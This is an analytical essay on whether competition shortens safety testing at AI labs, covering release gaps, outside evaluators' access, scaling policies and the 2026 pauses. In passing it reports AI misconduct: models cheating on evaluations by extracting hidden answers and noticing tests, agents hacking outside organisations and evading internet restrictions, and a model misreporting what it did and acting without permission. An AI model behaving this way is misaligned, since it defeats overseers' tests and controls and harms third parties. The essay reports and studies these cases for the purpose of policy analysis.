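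Competition had the opposite effect on security patches, which are updates that fix weaknesses in software. *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (2010), by Ashish Arora and three co-authors, compared weaknesses that affected different numbers of companies. Companies released patches sooner when the same weakness affected their rivals' products or those of companies in other markets. This evidence concerns actual rivalry and products that customers already use.

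Speed and safety go together in patching because the company already knows about the flaw. Customers can see whether it has released a patch and may compare it with a rival that has. Once another company fixes or reveals the flaw, attackers can learn about it too, so waiting becomes more dangerous. Testing before release is different because the tester is looking for undiscovered problems, and customers can't see what a shorter search missed.

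Competition might therefore make an AI lab repair a publicly known fault within days but spend less time looking for unknown faults in its next model. A lab that runs its models on its own servers can repair them for every customer at once. But it can't repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, or undo harm that happened before it learned of the fault.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

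The Boeing 737 MAX shows how competitive pressure can affect safety at a company with experienced engineers, an outside regulator and a great deal to lose. In December 2010, when Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. In July 2011, American Airlines, which had long bought new jets only from Boeing, agreed to buy 260 from Airbus. Boeing launched the 737 MAX the following month, putting new engines on its existing 737 instead of developing a new aircraft.

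The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX differ in what they attribute to competition. The September 2020 final report by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says that Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and links this pressure to efforts to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing production. It also says Boeing was determined to spare airlines the expense of simulator training for their 737 pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the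 MAX required that training.

Neither the Indonesian nor the Ethiopian accident investigators named competition with Airbus as a cause of the crashes. The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond and the lack of information about MCAS in the pilots' manuals. Accident investigators usually look for failures that someone can correct, so the omission doesn't mean that they ruled competition out. But the claim that competition contributed rests mainly on the committee's report, and the committee could not observe how Boeing would have acted without a rival.

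More than five years passed between the launch of the MAX and its approval by the Federal Aviation Administration in March 2017, so the case also doesn't show that Boeing simply ran out of time for tests. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A company can therefore have a long testing period and still fail to act on an inconvenient result. The number of weeks between an AI lab finishing a model and releasing it would not reveal this kind of failure.

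Boeing was responding to Airbus, an established rival that had just won a major customer, so the case concerns actual rivalry more than a threat of entry. Airlines could compare the A320neo's published fuel savings with whatever Boeing offered. They couldn't easily see the weakness in the MCAS software, because most pilots didn't know it existed. Boeing therefore had a stronger commercial reason to match the fuel savings quickly than to re-examine the software.

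AI customers can similarly judge a model's coding much more easily than its safety. But American regulators had to certify the 737 MAX before it could enter service, and they grounded it for 20 months after the second crash. A leading AI lab can release a model in the United States without a comparable certificate, so its customers and the public depend more on tests that the lab chooses.

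## How fast leading AI labs release and how long they test

AI labs announce a model's release date but seldom publish how long they tested it, so there is much better evidence on release timing than on the length of safety testing.

### The gaps between releases

The table lists OpenAI's main releases since GPT-4. The dates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are approximate. The date for GPT-5.6 Sol is the month in which METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, published its evaluation of the model (METR, 2026).

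| OpenAI model | Release | Weeks since the release above |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 61 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 17 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 24 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 11 |
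| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | about 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 11 |

The first three gaps were all at least 17 weeks. Since GPT-5, the typical gap has been about ten.

These figures depend on which models count as main releases. Adding GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI previewed in November 2023, would split the first gap into gaps of eight and six months. OpenAI released four cheaper GPT-6 models between 22 September and 26 October 2026, and counting them would cut the average gap that autumn from 11 weeks to less than three. In one tracker cited by R&D World (2026), the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 days in the first part of 2026. All of these counts show releases getting faster, but by different amounts.

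Anthropic sells several lines of models at once, so it makes more sense to compare each model with its predecessor in the same line. The dates come mainly from Anthropic's own announcements, including *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) and *Announcements*.

| Line | Models compared | Average gap in weeks |
|---|---|---:|
| Sonnet | 4.5 (29 September 2025) to 5 (30 June 2026), with 4.6 in between | 20 |
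| Opus | 4.5 (24 November 2025) to 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 10 |
| Opus | 4.6 to 5.5 (22 September 2026), with 4.7, 4.8 and 5 in between | 8 |
| Fable | 5.1 (1 September 2026) to 5.2 (9 November 2026) | 10 |

A lab with more model lines releases models more often, even if it doesn't update any one line more often. Anthropic released at least four models in the ten weeks from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, but customers who wanted its best generally available model still waited the full ten weeks for a new one.

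Anthropic passed OpenAI, its main challenger, in revenue during 2026. Both labs now update their best models about every ten weeks, but this doesn't show how fast either would release models without the other.

### Launches on the same day

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). ForkLog, a news site, reports that both companies had chosen the same date and time, and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. If so, Anthropic cared about being first, but launching 15 minutes earlier can't have meaningfully shortened its testing.

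The two labs again launched within hours of each other on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* notes that the heads of both companies had called for slower AI development days before. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 came close to its flagship at a 20% lower price, and OpenAI's new models were cheaper, faster versions of GPT-6 Astra. The labs were therefore competing at least partly on price.

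Labs that release this often will sometimes choose the same day by chance. If two labs each made ten launches on random working days between January and mid-November, the chance of them sharing at least two dates would be about one in 15. If they launched only from Tuesday to Thursday, it would be about one in six. Sharing two dates is therefore weak evidence that the labs react to each other. Launching within minutes of each other is stronger evidence, but only that they react in how they time releases.

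### What is on record about testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It began recruiting outside experts to test the model that August, according to the system card (a lab's account of a model's tests and risks). miclchen quotes the passage in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI also spent part of those months training the model to behave better, so testing alone took at most seven months.

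GPT-4o is the best-documented case of shortened testing, because OpenAI confirmed the main fact. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush their tests to meet a May launch date. Three people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's leaders had set the date. Before the tests began, OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party.

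A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that the tests had taken one week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said a week was enough. The team had held rehearsals for several weeks beforehand and booked evaluators in different cities. It had agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version that the team had already tested. OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

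OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a much longer process, in which more than 100 outside testers used versions of the model from early March 2024 until late June, including about ten weeks before the launch. Both accounts can be true, because the outside testers used unfinished versions, while the single week covered OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic dangers.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, says GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of o3 had only days. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. This directly supports the claim that competition shortens testing, but the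 sources were anonymous, and the companies named were existing competitors rather than potential entrants.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to Outsource Accelerator. Former employees also objected that OpenAI tested intermediate versions, called checkpoints, instead of the models it released. OpenAI said the two were nearly identical.

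METR worked on o3 for about three weeks, so not every tester had only days. Some had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The comparison with GPT-4 is also between a single group's access to one model and the whole testing period for the other.

The next table compares how long outside evaluators had access to models. Most of the figures come from a compilation by miclchen, who had an AI model do the research, spot-checked and corrected the results, and advises readers to check the original sources. METR confirms in its report that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release.

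| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | mostly one week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | less than a week |
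| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks. The UK institute's time with Claude models rose from less than a week to 8 days, then fell to 3 working days. The list also leaves out every model whose developer didn't publish a testing period, and those periods could have been shorter or longer.

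Testing time did not consistently increase with the gap between releases. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4, but OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic dangers took one week. METR had its longest period of access in summer 2025, when OpenAI was releasing more often than in 2023.

The strongest first-hand evidence of time pressure in 2026 comes from the system card for Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic says that its staff used the model "under time pressure" to fix and analyse the tests meant to assess it. A model with harmful goals could use that opportunity to distort its own results. Anthropic found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6, but warned that staff working to tight deadlines might accept code they didn't fully understand.

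Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, Mowshowitz argues that outside testers needed more than the few days they received, although he expects he would have approved the release after proper tests.

Anthropic was still the challenger by revenue when it released Opus 4.6. It has been less specific about how it tested the models it has released as the leader. According to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, Anthropic said only that it had tested Fable 5.2 extensively before release. So outsiders can't tell whether taking the lead made Anthropic test for more or less time.

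### The "code red" of December 2025

OpenAI still led in revenue at the end of 2025, so its response to Google's Gemini 3 is the nearest thing on record to a threatened leader speeding up. Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told employees to delay advertising in ChatGPT and focus on improving the models, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

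OpenAI had finished or nearly finished GPT-5.2 before the code red. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that some customers had been trying the model for several weeks. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, said the company had worked on it for many months. She said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its date.

The claim that OpenAI brought the date forward rests on weaker sources. The blog jitendra.co (2025) cites The Verge and The Information as reporting that the launch could come as early as 9 December. *OpenAI’s Code Red*, a post on another site, says OpenAI had originally planned the launch for later in the holiday season. If that meant later in December, OpenAI moved the launch up by at most about three weeks. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025) adds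 that some employees apparently wanted to postpone the launch to develop the model further.

OpenAI had a reason to deny that it had rushed, so Simo's statement doesn't settle whether it did. But she confirmed that the company moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT. A rival's launch changed how OpenAI used its resources, and may also have changed the release date. None of these accounts shows that OpenAI shortened its safety tests. Simo said that GPT-5.2 improved on almost every aspect of safety the company measured, including how it responded to users at risk of self-harm.

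Altman later said that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared. OpenAI had therefore reacted partly to the threat of losses that didn't occur. But Google was already a large competitor with a new model on sale, so the episode can't show how OpenAI would respond to a firm that hadn't yet entered the market.

### Other reasons for faster releases

#### Smaller steps

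A lab can release more often by dividing the same progress into smaller steps. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training. A lab can repeat that work several times on one base model and release each result. It can also turn one model into several products. For example, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.

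A model that improves only slightly on the last one may need less testing. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "low-risk incremental improvement" on GPT-5 for the dangers METR studied. GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes, and the newer model could complete half of those that take about 2 hours and 40 minutes. METR could build on its earlier work, so two weeks of testing instead of three seems less worrying.

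Suppose one lab releases a model every six months and tests each for four weeks, while another releases every two months and tests each for ten days. The second lab spends slightly more time testing overall, 30 days every six months compared with 28. But ten days may be too short for some important tests, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous biology. Several small improvements can also add up to a dangerous capability that testers would miss if they only compared each model with the previous version.

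This explanation doesn't fit every release. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 included improvements to its initial training as well as to later stages. Smaller steps may themselves be a response to competition, if a lab releases each improvement immediately because it fears a rival will release something better before its own next big model is ready.

#### AI-assisted development

ForkLog reports that OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to find faults in the system and assess its performance. Altman said this greatly sped up the release, according to Deep News' *AI Programming Battle Ignites as OpenAI and Anthropic Simultaneously Launch New Models*. He was promoting a programming tool, so he had a reason to emphasise its usefulness.

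Faster development could increase the pressure to shorten testing even if competition stayed the same. If a lab takes 20 weeks to build a model and four to test it, testing takes 17% of the total time. If AI halves the building time, testing's share rises to 29%, and managers who want an earlier release have more reason to shorten it.

#### Automated tests

OpenAI's defence of its shorter tests is plausible for some of the work, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. METR had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max attempt about 170 tasks within its two-week evaluation.

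Models have become harder to test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. The Straits Times reports that Opus 5.5 often suspected it was being evaluated, and that Anthropic acknowledged this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Automation saves time on running tests, but people still have to interpret the results.

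#### Revenue and share sales

Both companies need revenue to justify enormous investments, and they compete with each other and with cheap Chinese models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the day before it began presenting its planned share sale to investors. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* links the launch to both the sale and the competition.

The share sale may have determined the exact release date without changing Anthropic's pace. Fable 5.2 came ten weeks after Fable 5.1, about the same gap as between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 the previous winter. OpenAI had postponed its share sale until 2027 but still released GPT-6.2 a week later, so a coming share sale can't explain why both labs release so often. Fear of a rival also affects these financial plans, because a company that loses customers will find it harder to raise money.

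### Why days are a poor measure of testing

The amount of testing depends on the number of testers as well as the number of days. Twenty people testing a model for ten days do twice as much work as five people testing for 20 days. Microsoft had more than 70 experts test versions of GPT-5 over several weeks, according to miclchen. Other labs that report "several weeks" of testing may use far fewer people.

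The length of testing also depends on when the count begins. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 while it was still training the model, so counting only the days between the final version and the launch leaves out much of that testing. The single week for GPT-4o leaves out the rehearsals. But tests of an earlier version can miss dangers that later training introduces, so a lab shouldn't count all of them as tests of the model it releases.

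Evaluators may also be unable to use all the time between receiving a model and its launch. Apollo received its first version of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January, 12 days before the launch, and a second version two days later, but it indicated that its real testing window was shorter than those dates imply. Evaluators lose time when access starts on a weekend, or when it ends well before launch so that the lab can read the results.

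More testing time wouldn't always produce a clearer answer. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, but the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable, and another week of the same tests probably wouldn't have solved the problem.

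METR also argues that a conventional test before release can't establish whether a model has learned to hide bad behaviour from the company's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. An evaluator with full access for three days might therefore learn more about some dangers than one who has three weeks but can only send the model questions.

Evaluators' independence matters too. OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication for both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the company didn't make it change any conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

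### Government access and staged releases

Some practices introduced since 2025 lengthen the time between finishing a model and selling it to everyone. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to models with advanced cybersecurity abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A classified test determines which models qualify. R&D World reports that the arrangement is voluntary and that the period is down from 90 days.

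Labs have also started to release their most capable models in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos to about 50 partners, including Mozilla, which used it to fix 271 security flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners. It also restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, because of biological risks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the largest risks. METR got access to GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before the launch, though its evaluation took only three weeks. The later access periods in the table were all shorter than 20 business days. The labs may still have met the code, because their own staff may have tested for longer.

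A longer wait before release doesn't have to make releases less frequent, because a lab can work on its next model during the wait. If a lab finishes a model every 49 days and each then waits 30 days for government review, customers still get a new model every 49 days, but each arrives 30 days later.

The wait is also easier to accept if rivals face it too, but a voluntary rule gives each lab less assurance that they will. R&D World notes that cheap open models fall below the order's threshold for now, and a leader that fears those models could shorten or skip the review. It might also finish its own tests sooner to make room for the government's, so 30 days of review would add fewer than 30 days of testing.

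### Data that would reveal the effect of a threat

A good first step would be to examine the labs' internal schedules, because without the original plan nobody can tell whether a release was early, late or on time. For example, if OpenAI's plan on the day before Gemini 3 appeared was to release GPT-5.2 on 22 December, the actual release on 11 December would be 11 days early. If the company's launches usually slipped by four days, a better estimate of the change would be 15 days.

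Testing logs would show how OpenAI saved the 15 days. A useful log would record which tests ran on which version, how many people and how much computing power each test used, and which problems remained open at release. If OpenAI ran the same tests it had planned, it would have saved the time elsewhere, perhaps by preparing its servers sooner. A dropped test for biological dangers would be much stronger evidence that competition had reduced safety.

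Surprise launches by rivals are especially useful to study because they change the competition overnight, while a lab's staff, tools and financial plans stay almost the same. Researchers could compare the lab's schedules just before and after the launch. They could also compare a product that competes directly with the rival's new model with one that doesn't. If the lab moved up only the competing product's release, a general improvement in its tools would be an unlikely explanation.

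Public release dates alone can't show whether a lab rushed a model out to answer a rival. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and less than two months after abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems, according to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). OpenAI may have hurried to respond to Anthropic, but it could also have had the model ready for weeks and waited for Anthropic to launch first, or followed an unrelated plan.

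A surprise launch also shows only how a lab responds to a rival that has already acted. To study the threat of entry, researchers would need news that made future competition more or less likely without changing current products. In cable television, Seamans could use state laws that stopped cities from entering the market. In AI, the nearest equivalent might be a sudden export rule that cut a challenger off from advanced chips but left the leader's own supply unchanged. If the leader then tested its next models for longer than it had planned, that would be better evidence of the threat's effect than anything now on record. Each lab makes only about five main releases a year, so researchers would need records from several labs to separate such an effect from chance.

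## Safety commitments and pauses when rivals are close

Labs keep their release schedules private, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both published what they would do about safety if a rival came close. Both paused some of their work in 2026, so readers can compare the promises with what the labs did.

### When Anthropic promises to delay

Anthropic's main safety commitment is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, first published in 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026, lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon needed strong protection against misuse and theft.

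Anthropic promised that if it lacked a required safeguard for a model and couldn't find an adequate substitute, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete it. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

A footnote in Anthropic's safety policy made an exception for competition. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its own models would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to regulate.

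Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and made competitors central to the promise. Anthropic now commits itself to a delay in only two situations:

1. **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
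2. **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

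Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) sets a demanding standard for a "highly capable" model. A model roughly meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's help with research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. A lab could therefore lead the market by a wide margin and still not have to delay, because its best model fell short of this standard.

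Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the argument that a developer that stopped to add safeguards while others carried on would fall behind, and less responsible developers could take the lead. The argument is strongest if rivals would not follow the developer's example.

People close to the policy disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that earlier versions had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the post replies that an early description of such policies referred to delaying AI "if needed", and that it would be odd to read this as "unless others don't". The footnote supports the first view, but a reader of the main text would have expected Anthropic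 to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but kept the option. Some press reports overstated the change. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that pauses would no longer apply if Anthropic believed it wasn't in the lead. In April, Anthropic clarified on its policy page that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and the July version of the policy adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the two commitments don't cover. Rivals can't rely on an option as they could on a promise, so the change makes it harder for Anthropic to persuade others to slow down with it.

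Anthropic was still behind OpenAI in revenue when it made the change, so this is evidence of a challenger loosening its commitments under competition. It has kept the looser version since taking the lead.

### OpenAI's clauses on rivals

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. The version of April 2025 includes a clause for the case in which another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for that danger, but only if it:

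- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to revise its safety rules, so these conditions may change (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

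OpenAI's 2018 charter, by contrast, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter suggests that this might typically apply when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

This would be the opposite of preemption, because OpenAI would stop competing just when it was about to lose. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious enough and close enough to success. A rival's lead in revenue doesn't meet the condition, and OpenAI kept launching models to compete with Anthropic's throughout 2026.

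### A large lead and a small one

Each commitment would affect a leading lab differently depending on how close its rivals were.

| Commitment | Leader far ahead | Leader with a rival close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | Pauses if it lacks the required safeguards | The same, but may lower its requirements if the rival lacks safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy since then | Delays a highly capable model until it has contained the risk or lost its lead | Has to delay only if all its close rivals are careful and it is less so |
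| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Keeps its required safeguards | May lower them if the rival has a comparable system with weaker ones |
| OpenAI's charter | No effect | Stops competing if the rival is safety-conscious and likely to succeed first |

Under Anthropic's current policy, the size of its lead limits how long it must delay a model for safety work. Suppose it has a highly capable model that needs six more months of safety work, its nearest rival is four months behind, and it considers any lead of more than one month significant. It must delay for three months, after which its lead is down to one month and it may go ahead with half of the work done. If the rival had been only two months behind, Anthropic would have had to delay for only one month. The promised delay is therefore a month shorter for each month closer the rival is.

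In the same example, OpenAI's clause would keep its full safeguards in place for four months, until the rival finished its system. OpenAI could then reduce them, but they would still have to be stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's commitment therefore weakens in response to the threat of competition, while OpenAI's weakens only once a competing system exists.

Secrecy further weakens Anthropic's first commitment. The company has to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Because labs hide much of their research, Anthropic may not know how far its rivals have got, and in that case it doesn't have to wait.

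Additional close rivals weaken the second commitment, because one careless rival is enough to cancel it. If each rival independently has an 80% chance of taking strong precautions, the chance that all of them do is 64% with two rivals and 33% with five.

### The pauses of August and September

The first pauses followed accidents during tests. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations in tests that staff had set up wrongly.

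OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for good results. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks for training aimed at deployment, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. OpenAI's share of business spending then rose to nearly 60% of the two labs' total, so the pause did it no obvious commercial harm.

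At about the same time, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the day after the post.

Anthropic's two measures could affect safety in opposite ways. Pausing the riskier environments slows research and gives staff time to make them safer. Halting evaluations prevents further accidents, but it also means models get less testing before release, unless the lab postpones releases until the evaluations can resume.

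OpenAI paused work again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It set no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). It continued to release cheaper GPT-6 models until late October.

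OpenAI also published guidelines for deciding when new training is safe enough to begin. Mowshowitz notes that the guidelines require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and provide for pausing a run if necessary. He thinks them good but not sufficient for much more capable systems.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. The new model wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

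The decision not to release the new model is good evidence that a lab can stop a release despite pressure from a rival. Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 only six days earlier, and Mowshowitz thought the decision left Anthropic in a strong position.

However, these faults would also have annoyed paying customers. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A lab has a stronger commercial reason to hold back a model that misleads its customers than one that works well for them but could help a criminal harm somebody else.

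The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. The two Astra models that customers received came out 11 weeks apart, close to OpenAI's usual interval.

Anthropic gained customers that autumn, though not necessarily because of OpenAI's caution. In the week to 15 November, two days before GPT-6.2 appeared, OpenAI received about 39% of what Ramp's customers spent on the two labs, well below its earlier peak of nearly 60%. The two figures may not come from the same data, however. Anthropic had also launched Opus 5.5 at a lower price and then Fable 5.2, which could explain the change without OpenAI's pause.

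### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. It had also moved the start of early training for its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said the six-week training delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

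Anthropic is using the slowdown in developing its new models to move technical staff to safety work and to build computing systems that better protect its models against theft. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that dozens of employees have moved and more than 100 others will follow. Anthropic will review its progress in January and extend the slowdown if it isn't satisfied.

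Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. If it trains a model every 10 weeks and needs to use each one to start on the next, the wait would stretch the cycle to 12 weeks, and it would complete just over four models a year instead of about five. The effect would be smaller if work on successive models overlapped.

Of the pauses, Anthropic's six-week delay is the most relevant to how a threatened leader behaves. Anthropic had the most revenue, and OpenAI had released a new flagship less than two weeks earlier. Anthropic's published commitments probably didn't require the delay, because it could hardly claim clear evidence that no rival was close. The delay affects research speed as well as release timing, and six weeks is long in an industry where the median stay in the capability lead has been about seven weeks.

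How much Anthropic loses by pausing is harder to judge. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement. At its usual ten-week interval, the next Fable model wasn't due until mid-January, so a release pause that ended then might not delay that line at all. The pause is more likely to delay the Opus line, because a successor to Opus 5.5 was due by mid-November at the average interval of eight weeks. Any loss from starting the next model's training late won't show until 2027.

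Anthropic may also have found it easier to slow down after raising money. Its shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose on the news. This suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to do lasting damage, although one day's share price is weak evidence. Nolan also notes that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, which gave it another reason to pause.

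### What the labs say about slowing down alone

Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed three steps:

1. Labs let independent evaluators work inside them, with access like an employee's.
2. Democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

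Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own. The other two need governments or rivals to take part. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI lab, soon voiced support for the idea of pacing. A lab gives up much less by supporting a slowdown for everyone than by slowing down before the others do.

Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect the labs' intellectual property. If he is right, the wish to keep secrets from rivals limits outside scrutiny, a first step that could help labs trust each other enough to slow down.

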